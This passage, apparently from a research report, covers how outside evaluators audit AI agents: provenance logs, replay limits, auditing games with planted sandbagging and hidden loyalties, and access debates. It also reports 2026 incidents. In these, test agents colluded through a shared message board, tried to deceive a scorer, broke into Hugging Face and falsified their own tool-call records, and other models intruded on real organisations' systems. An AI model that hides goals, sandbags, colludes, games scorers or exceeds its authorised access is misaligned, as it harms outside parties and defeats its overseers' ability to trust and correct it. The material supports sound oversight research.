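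HarnessAudit records what an agent did, but its log has no separate entries for summaries or changes to memory. Shah and Kathrotia propose adding them by recording every transfer of information between an agent's stores. For example, when the harness writes a note, it records which messages the note came from, how trusted those messages' sources are, and who wrote the note. Each record includes a *hash*, a short code computed from the previous record, so if a record is later changed or deleted, the hash in the next record no longer matches.

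A test of the idea used 240 artificial runs. Half contained a deliberate fault, such as a summary that omitted a user's constraint or a memory that no longer recorded its source.

| Type of record | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
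| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The simple checks, which don't use a language model, missed only constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrasing. Without links from each piece of information to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The records were small, averaging 524 bytes, and each typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

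Shah and Kathrotia designed the records to expose these kinds of fault, so the records would probably reveal fewer faults in a live system. They would still give an evaluator a much shorter list of items to test. If the loan agent's note about Riverside came from three rejection letters, the evaluator can start by removing those letters. The links show that the letters contributed to the note, and she can use replay to check whether the note affected the agent's decision.

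### Why a replay may differ from the original

Even with a saved context, the evaluator rarely controls everything that affects a replay.

The provider may add a system prompt containing instructions that neither the evaluator nor the bank can see. A replay through the same service includes this prompt, so the agent may behave as it did before. But the evaluator cannot remove the prompt to test its effect, and the provider may change it between replays.

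**State on the provider's servers.** To save time, a server may keep the results of processing earlier text in a *KV cache*. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open-weight models in which text from an abandoned step was no longer in the request but still affected the model through this cache. It changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all of them. They expect this mainly in sessions that stay open after the harness undoes a step. A fresh session avoids the leak, so if the leak affected the original agent, a clean replay may not reproduce its behaviour.

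If the provider has replaced the model, the evaluator is testing a different agent with the old agent's records. Replaying the unaltered context first can expose a large change in behavior. If the loan agent attached a second proof to nearly every recent Riverside application but does so in only half the replays, the evaluator should not use the replays to explain its earlier decisions. A similar rate is reassuring, but the new model could still be responding to different notes than the old one did.

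**Live tools.** The bank cannot send a real branch thousands of copies of an application. The evaluator can play back the tool's recorded replies, but only until the agent takes a new action, for which there is no recorded reply. HarnessAudit avoids this problem in most of its tasks by using simulated services that start from the same data each time and can respond to new actions. Realistic simulations take work to build, especially for agents that use a screen, because the evaluator cannot go back and capture the old version of a page that has changed. The loan agent is easier to test because the evaluator can stop each run just before the agent submits the application and look at the attached documents.

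### Protecting users' data

The loan agent's context contains customers' addresses, incomes and documents, which the bank may be unable to share with an outside evaluator. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the audit log with codes and keeping the full text in a restricted store. An evaluator can use the codes to trace where a note came from, but a replay needs text the agent can read. Substituting invented names and addresses would protect customers but might change the behaviour the evaluator wants to study.

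*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an outside auditor to check an agent's actions without reading them. The system, SealCall, uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Before the agent uses a tool, software under the user's control converts the task, the proposed action and relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor's server compares this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns an encrypted result, which the user's software decrypts to decide whether to allow the action.

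Encryption did not change any of the 760 decisions that Luo and colleagues compared. The encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds on average in a typical configuration. On 1,252 recorded actions, SealCall had an F1 score of 0.840, where 1 would mean that it caught every unsafe action and raised no false alarms. It wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions.

These scores overstate how well SealCall identifies what an agent is allowed to do. At a stricter setting, it scored 0.812, while a simple classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846. Luo and colleagues also wrote 80 sets of four cases in which the same action was safe or unsafe depending on details such as the authorised recipient. SealCall never classified all four cases in a set correctly. An auditor of the loan agent would need to make similar distinctions, because the same document might be required at one branch and unnecessary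 at another.

SealCall also checks one proposed action at a time, so it would not let an evaluator search a memory store or replay an altered context. For those tests, the evaluator could send her instructions to the bank, which would run the replays on its own systems and return only the counts. Customer data would stay inside the bank, but she would have to trust the bank to run the tests as she specified and report all the results.

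## Blind audits of models with planted secrets

An auditor who finds no hidden rule in the loan agent can't tell whether none exists or her methods missed it. To measure how often auditors miss a secret, researchers run *auditing games*. A red team gives a model a secret, usually through training. A blue team that doesn't know the secret then investigates the model under fixed limits on time and access. Because the red team knows the secret, the researchers can count how often the blue team finds it.

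A good game also includes models without secrets. Otherwise, a blue team could get a perfect score by accusing every model.

### Games with human auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning never revealed it. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activations into interpretable features, could recover it. The teams had different access to the model, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill and luck.

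Auditors did much worse in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two of the five models in the game were *sandbagging*, meaning that they hid their true ability on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

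The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one model correctly, accused all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. The probes flagged a sandbagger but also flagged harmless models.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team's final score was two out of five, slightly worse than random guessing would average.

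### Getting a model to reveal what it denies

A model may use information that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to do this. One gives hints about a secret word, another answers questions as if it knows the user's gender, and the third follows an extra instruction in its prompt, written in a simple code called Base64. A smaller language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret.

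The most effective method was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues it. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time when the secret was the user's gender or the coded instruction. Neither method requires access to the weights, but an ordinary chat window doesn't support them.

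White-box methods also helped, though less. One was the *logit lens*, which shows which words are most probable at intermediate stages of a model's computation. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of secret-word models, used it on a model whose word was "smile". The word became much more probable partway through the computation, although the model never wrote it.

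However, a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret. Cywiński and colleagues say this is why white-box methods did worse on direct questions. An auditor of the loan agent would face a similar problem, so she would have to read the activations while the agent handled an application where the rule mattered.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make an auditing method look better than it is. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word. After they added ten times as much unrelated material to the training data, none of the methods worked well on that word. Prefilling did better, though, when combined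 with a request to give the word in another language.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human blue team with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game many times. They made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, in four versions each. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run allowed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

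| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages written by the model, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", a white-box method | 22.3% |

The helper made a large difference. Without it, the same three black-box methods did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

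Giving the auditor extra tools sometimes made the results worse. Honesty steering alters a model's activations to make it more candid, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued these false leads. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models trained more strongly not to confess.

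The group of models that was hardest to audit had learned its behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate for this group was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that developed a hidden goal by accident, so the averages across all groups are a poor guide to how well an audit of such a model would work.

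AuditBench also can't measure how often an auditor would report a secret in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have one. Auditors get ten guesses per run, so they can make many false accusations and still succeed.

Some newer methods require the auditor to train the model, which an outside evaluator of the loan agent can't do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses a model's learning speed during fine-tuning as a sign of hidden behaviour.

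### When the auditor knows whom to suspect

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician, whom the paper doesn't name. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them for that politician's benefit, and otherwise behaved as normal assistants.

In new conversations that met both conditions, the models showed this loyalty about 70% of the time. When the user supported a different politician, the models showed it at most once in 100 conversations. Anyone who knew exactly what to try could therefore observe the loyalty easily.

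Auditors received one of five levels of information. The table gives the results of five scripted black-box methods, including direct questions and prefilling.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the kind of user that activates the loyalty | 0% |
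| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model |
| 5 | Both the name and the kind of user | Treated as a check, not as detection |

At level 3, the auditor knew when the loyalty would appear but still found nothing without the name. With the name, it succeeded in about 5% of attempts across the five methods. Direct questions worked best, succeeding in 10% to 17% of attempts.

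Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations. At the first three levels, its scores did not reliably distinguish the trained models from untouched ones, and the loyalty never appeared in its conversations.

Detection may have been possible even where the researchers recorded no successes. They made 30 attempts for each method, model and level, using ten prompts three times each. Even if the attempts were independent, no successes in 30 would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no white-box methods. The results are still good evidence that an auditor with a short list of general questions is likely to miss a narrow secret.

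False positives were also a problem. An AI judge screened the results of the scripted methods, but the researchers checked the cases it flagged and found that only 67% were genuine. After this check, the untouched models had no detections at any level. But in Petri's conversations at level 5, the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the trained model of the same size, so an auditor who compared only those two would have identified the wrong one. The prompts were extreme, and an ordinary model may give loyal-looking answers to them.

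A confession can be false too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns its auditors that a model without a planted behaviour still invents a goal under some prompts. The invented goals tend to be generic and to change from one answer to the next, so comparing answers from several fresh copies of the model can help expose them.

Another useful check is to change the suspect's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor all the details but substituted four other politicians, the scripted methods appeared to find loyalty in 4% to 8% of attempts, compared with 18% for the real politician. An evaluator could similarly test the loan agent with several branches and officers, because a difference between Riverside and the others is much stronger evidence than a single suspicious answer about Riverside.

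The secret was easier to find in the training data than in the model. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were, without mentioning loyalty. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. When 3.125% did, one of the three with the highest rating came from it. These numbers are small, but an auditor could learn whom to ask about from a single such conversation. For a rule learned in context, the agent's transcript is the equivalent of the training data.

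### The argument against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. An AI system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so auditors have to choose.
2. The choice affects what they find. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without removing the underlying flaw.
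3. Outputs alone don't show which part of a system caused a problem, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.
4. Access to weights and activations allows stronger methods. Auditors can calculate inputs that make the system fail, look for particular concepts inside it, or fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities.
5. Outside-the-box access to code, training data and details of deployment helps auditors design better tests and trace problems to their causes.
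6. Secure interfaces, on-site inspections and legal duties can keep the risk of leaks low.

They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny, and that audits should include them when the stakes require it.

The loyalty study supports the concern about choosing inputs, since auditors who didn't know the politician's name almost never chose the right ones. The case for white-box methods rests partly on what they could show in principle. For example, if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics than any number of sample conversations.

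White-box tools have not yet fulfilled this promise in the auditing games. Taylor and colleagues' probes raised false alarms, and in both AuditBench and the secret-knowledge study the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. This is a fair objection to relying on today's white-box tools, but a weaker one to giving auditors more access, because an auditor with the weights can still use every black-box method. The successful black-box tools also required control over the start of the model's reply or the format of the prompt, so the results support giving auditors more access than a chat window provides.

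*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that a black-box audit observes the actual system, so its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true of the inputs the auditor tried, but not necessarily of others. The sandbagging models behaved differently when the password was present, so a test without the password did not show how they would behave with it.

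An evaluator who can read and replay the agent's record can address some of the objections without the weights. The loan agent's transcript narrows the choice of inputs, and replaying the record with parts removed helps to find the cause. Casper and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since their outside-the-box category includes deployment details. White-box access would still help if the evaluator also had the agent's context.

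But the records may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers gave five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, invented personal facts during ordinary conversations and later questioned the assistants. The memory visible to users contained on average about 20% less information than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted the memories, all five assistants still revealed some of the facts. An evaluator who reads only the visible memory could miss information the agent still uses.

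### Secrets that come from the context

Most of the secrets in these games are in the models' weights, so an auditor can examine any copy of the model. But a rule that an agent learns in deployment is specific to that agent and its records.

A few studies do put the secret in the context or memory. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, the coded instruction is in the prompt, though the model was trained to follow it and keep it secret. Anyone who could read the prompt could decode the instruction in seconds, so the researchers chose an auditor model that couldn't read Base64. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an agent's context contains a private fact that an adversary tries to extract through conversation. A judge that knows the fact decides whether the adversary has succeeded.

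Other studies plant instructions in stored memory, as Tan and colleagues did to test their search for poisoned notes. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) compared a rule placed in the memory store with the same rule only in the context. The attack succeeded in 41.7% of sessions when the rule was only in the context and in 33.3% when it was only in the store. The retrieval log recorded the agent fetching the rule in every session when the store held it and in none when it didn't, so an auditor who had only that log would have missed the rule in the context.

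The closest match to learning in deployment is *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Tan and colleagues' tool of the same name. Each of its 50 simulated users has 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or a past event that still affects their decisions. The agent helps the user with ordinary tasks that may indirectly reveal these characteristics. A separate model then tries to reconstruct them from the agent's memory.

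The agents completed 99.9% of the tasks, even without memory, so task success did not measure what they had retained. Reconstructions from three of the memory systems scored 0.61 to 0.62 out of 1 with access to the whole memory store, and 0.47 to 0.54 with only the five most relevant entries for each characteristic. Preferences were much easier to recover than single events.

One of these systems stored every message word for word, but the model doing the reconstruction still recovered only 67% of the characteristics that, according to an AI judge, the conversations had revealed. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people who checked 30 of the apparent failures agreed in only 22 cases that the information was there. Even so, an auditor with a complete record can miss important information in it.

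This auditor also knew which 31 characteristics to look for. The benchmark tests whether the information is in memory but not whether the agent would act on it. None of these studies has an agent infer a rule from its own experience and then compares how well blind auditors with different kinds of access find that rule.

An experiment to do this could use simulated banks:

1. A program draws a hidden rule for each of half the banks, such as a branch or an officer that requires a second proof of address. The other banks have no hidden rule.
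2. An agent handles forty applications at each bank, with its weights fixed. Nobody tells it the rule.
3. The researchers test copies of each agent on new applications, including some on which similar rules would give different results. This establishes what the agent has learned, which may differ from the bank's rule.
4. Each auditor gets one kind of access: a fresh copy of the model, a conversation with the agent, the agent's records, records with replay, or all of these with the weights.
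5. The auditor states the agent's rule, or reports that it has none, and predicts what it will do with further applications.

The fresh copy serves as a control, because an auditor who is given it and still finds the rule must be guessing from what banks usually require. The researchers should also vary how much the auditors know in advance, as Lamerton and Roger did. They should tell some agents to keep what they learn confidential, because otherwise an auditor might find the rule just by asking.

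To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 80%, the researchers would need about 40 agents per kind of access, each with a learned rule. AI auditors would make that affordable. Audits of the agents without a rule would show how often auditors with each kind of access report a rule that doesn't exist.

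## Investigations of deployed agents and the access they had

In the proposed experiment with simulated banks, the researchers would choose the rule and then see which auditors find it. Investigators of a real incident have to work back from what an agent did to what it had inferred. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Although these agents worked inside the laboratories, not for customers, their records are evidence of how much an outsider can reconstruct when nobody wrote the rule down beforehand.

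### A false belief about the scorer

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a target program using a particular flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a *flag*, a piece of data in the target. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

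Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents had learned something false about the test.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents given such targets soon worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking in. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts to see how agents had got them. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way.

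This mistake explains why the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer when they already had the answers. An investigator who assumed the agents understood the test would have struggled to make sense of their behaviour. The belief also spread from one context to another when the agent that started the board told a newcomer with the same task that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its flag. The newcomer then assigned work to many others.

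### Finding out which records were missing

OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators could also question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke with nine of them.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to the transcripts they had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six.

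OpenAI then searched the test runs from that week for any mention of the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators repeated their check with 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least about 95% of the messages came from agents in that set. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

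An auditor of the loan agent could use the same method. She could pick applications at random from the branch's own files and check whether each appears in the transcripts the bank gave her.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. For each kind, Sol picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand. The analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

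### Why the agents attacked

To find out what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, the investigators had Sol examine the 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
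| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When Sol had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. The agents' situation supports this, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and so had little reason to look for a genuine solution.

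However, 97 and 89 are close, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt. The investigators did not have time to check Sol's classifications in detail.

The sample also contains only agents that joined the attack. Interest in the scorer was common on the board, so agents that stayed out may have mentioned it just as often. Comparing the two groups would help show whether this interest led agents to attack, but over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined, which leaves few for comparison. Participation was about 20% before one agent showed that an attack could work, so the opportunity itself clearly mattered.

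An investigator could test the explanation more directly by restoring agents' contexts from just before they joined and replaying them with a simulated Hugging Face. She could tell some copies that the site held nothing about the scorer, and others that it held no solutions. If the first message prevented more attacks than the second, that would be good evidence for the investigators' conclusion. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and the investigators could not query it.

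### How far to trust the records

The agents tried to falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain a false record of a tool call, in which the agent appeared to run one command but received the output of another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones.

The agents' reasoning may be more reliable than these tool records. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning, and a search for attempts to manipulate the reasoning found none. Still, an agent can leave something that influenced it out of its reasoning without trying to deceive anyone.

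Using Sol to read the transcripts created another problem, because Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. They did not catch Sol lying, but are not confident they would have noticed. A second reading by an unrelated model, with people checking the disagreements, would have given some protection against these errors.

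### Comparing the accounts

Redwood's account and METR's come from the same investigation, so Redwood's does not independently confirm METR's. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) gives the same explanation: the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, writing in its technical report that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had similarly reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The accounts may partly describe different times. OpenAI dates the first requests for material from Hugging Face to July 8, while the 100 agents in Sol's analysis joined on July 11. Some agents may have looked for solutions before the larger group arrived with questions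 about the scorer.

OpenAI's report also covers earlier events that were outside the investigators' remit. Agents had already built message boards during training in May, and OpenAI trained the internal research model while such a board existed. That model may have learned in training to look for other agents, even though the agents' belief about the scorer came from their contexts. It is not possible to tell from the July transcripts how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from context. OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training from the investigators' report, and those details might have helped to separate the two.

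Wijk and colleagues could not assess OpenAI's response either. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their work. OpenAI reports that its security staff linked an alert on June 27 to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as missed warnings.

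### The Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

An investigator would want to know whether the models realised that the systems were real. She could find the first clear sign in each transcript that they were real, and compare the model's reasoning and actions before and after it. With replay, she could also remove the statement about the simulation and see whether the model still attacked.

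Such incidents can be very hard to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth incident happened in January but came to light only in August, after Anthropic had disclosed the other three. If each incident occupied a single transcript, an auditor who read a random 1% of the 481 million transcripts (nearly five million) would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the four. She would need to search the whole collection, and the developer would need to have kept it for at least seven months.

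Anthropic produced this reconstruction itself. To get an independent one, it signed an extendable eight-week agreement with METR. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This is broader access than investigators had at OpenAI, where the company set the dates and they had to request each dataset.

### What cases add to benchmarks

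A case can reveal a kind of learning that no experimenter thought to test. A benchmark designer might plant a rule for agents to discover, but is unlikely to plan for hundreds of agents to organise around a false rule from a published paper.

However, the Hugging Face case cannot show how often such a belief leads to an attack. The test included tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators studied only agents that had used the message board. Other agents may have held the same belief and given up. There was also no control group of agents that knew how the scorer worked. OpenAI could establish that the agents were wrong about the scorer, but nobody could check Sol's interpretation of their motives against a known answer, as researchers can when they plant a rule.

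A benchmark could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could give agents impossible tasks in a sealed simulation, and let half of them read a paper describing a check on their transcripts. Comparing the two groups would show how much the belief changes behaviour. The result might not carry over to 1,200 agents working together for several days, so the researchers would also have to vary the number of agents and the length of the run.

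### From incident reviews to embedded evaluators

In March 2026, outside review could still consist mainly of reading a developer's own assessment, as when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. After the Hugging Face attack, METR argued for much deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to ask whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

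In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators and give them employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who could publish what. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

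Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR is currently the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

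On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire will study models' internal activations.

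thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories and describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. It is voluntary, so an evaluator's access still depends on what each company agrees to.

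Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if these are not enough to assess whether the provider is complying with the law, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.

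| Arrangement | Access | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Record | OpenAI's test runs |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents | Record | Anthropic's test runs, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Record and probably replay; model architecture excluded | Models and their use inside Anthropic; customer data excluded |
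| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | None of the four levels; part of a written risk report | Anthropic's account of biological and chemical risks |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | From black-box to white-box, depending on the evaluator | Models in training and internal use |
| White House accord | No fixed level | Depends on each company's arrangements |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Black-box, with deeper technical access on request | Providers and their models |

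None of these arrangements is designed to examine a particular customer's agent. The Commission could ask a provider for records of an incident, but Article 92 concerns the model, which would not contain what the loan agent learned from its forty applications.

### Independence, secrecy and privacy

Critics of these arrangements worry that the companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back, and other companies may decide not to invite anyone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about deterring other companies influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credit.

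The right to publish a conclusion is also of limited value if readers cannot see the evidence. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they describe.

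Under a different restriction, Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but OpenAI could also refuse to confirm a remark because it is embarrassing. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its findings. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

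Developers have good reasons for some restrictions, because details of a model's training or architecture could help competitors, and agents' raw reasoning may reveal those details. But the same details can be essential to an investigation, as the unanswered questions about the internal research model's training show. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it is inspecting.

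Privacy is a stronger argument for withholding records when they belong to customers. Anthropic's exclusion of customer data protects those customers, but it also prevents METR from studying what their agents have learned.

The bank could provide its loan agent's records itself, but they might contain less than the investigators had at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues relied largely on the agents' raw reasoning to infer their motives, and providers often withhold that reasoning from customers. Without that reasoning, the bank's auditor could see that the agent had started attaching a second proof of address, but would have to rely more on replay to find out why.
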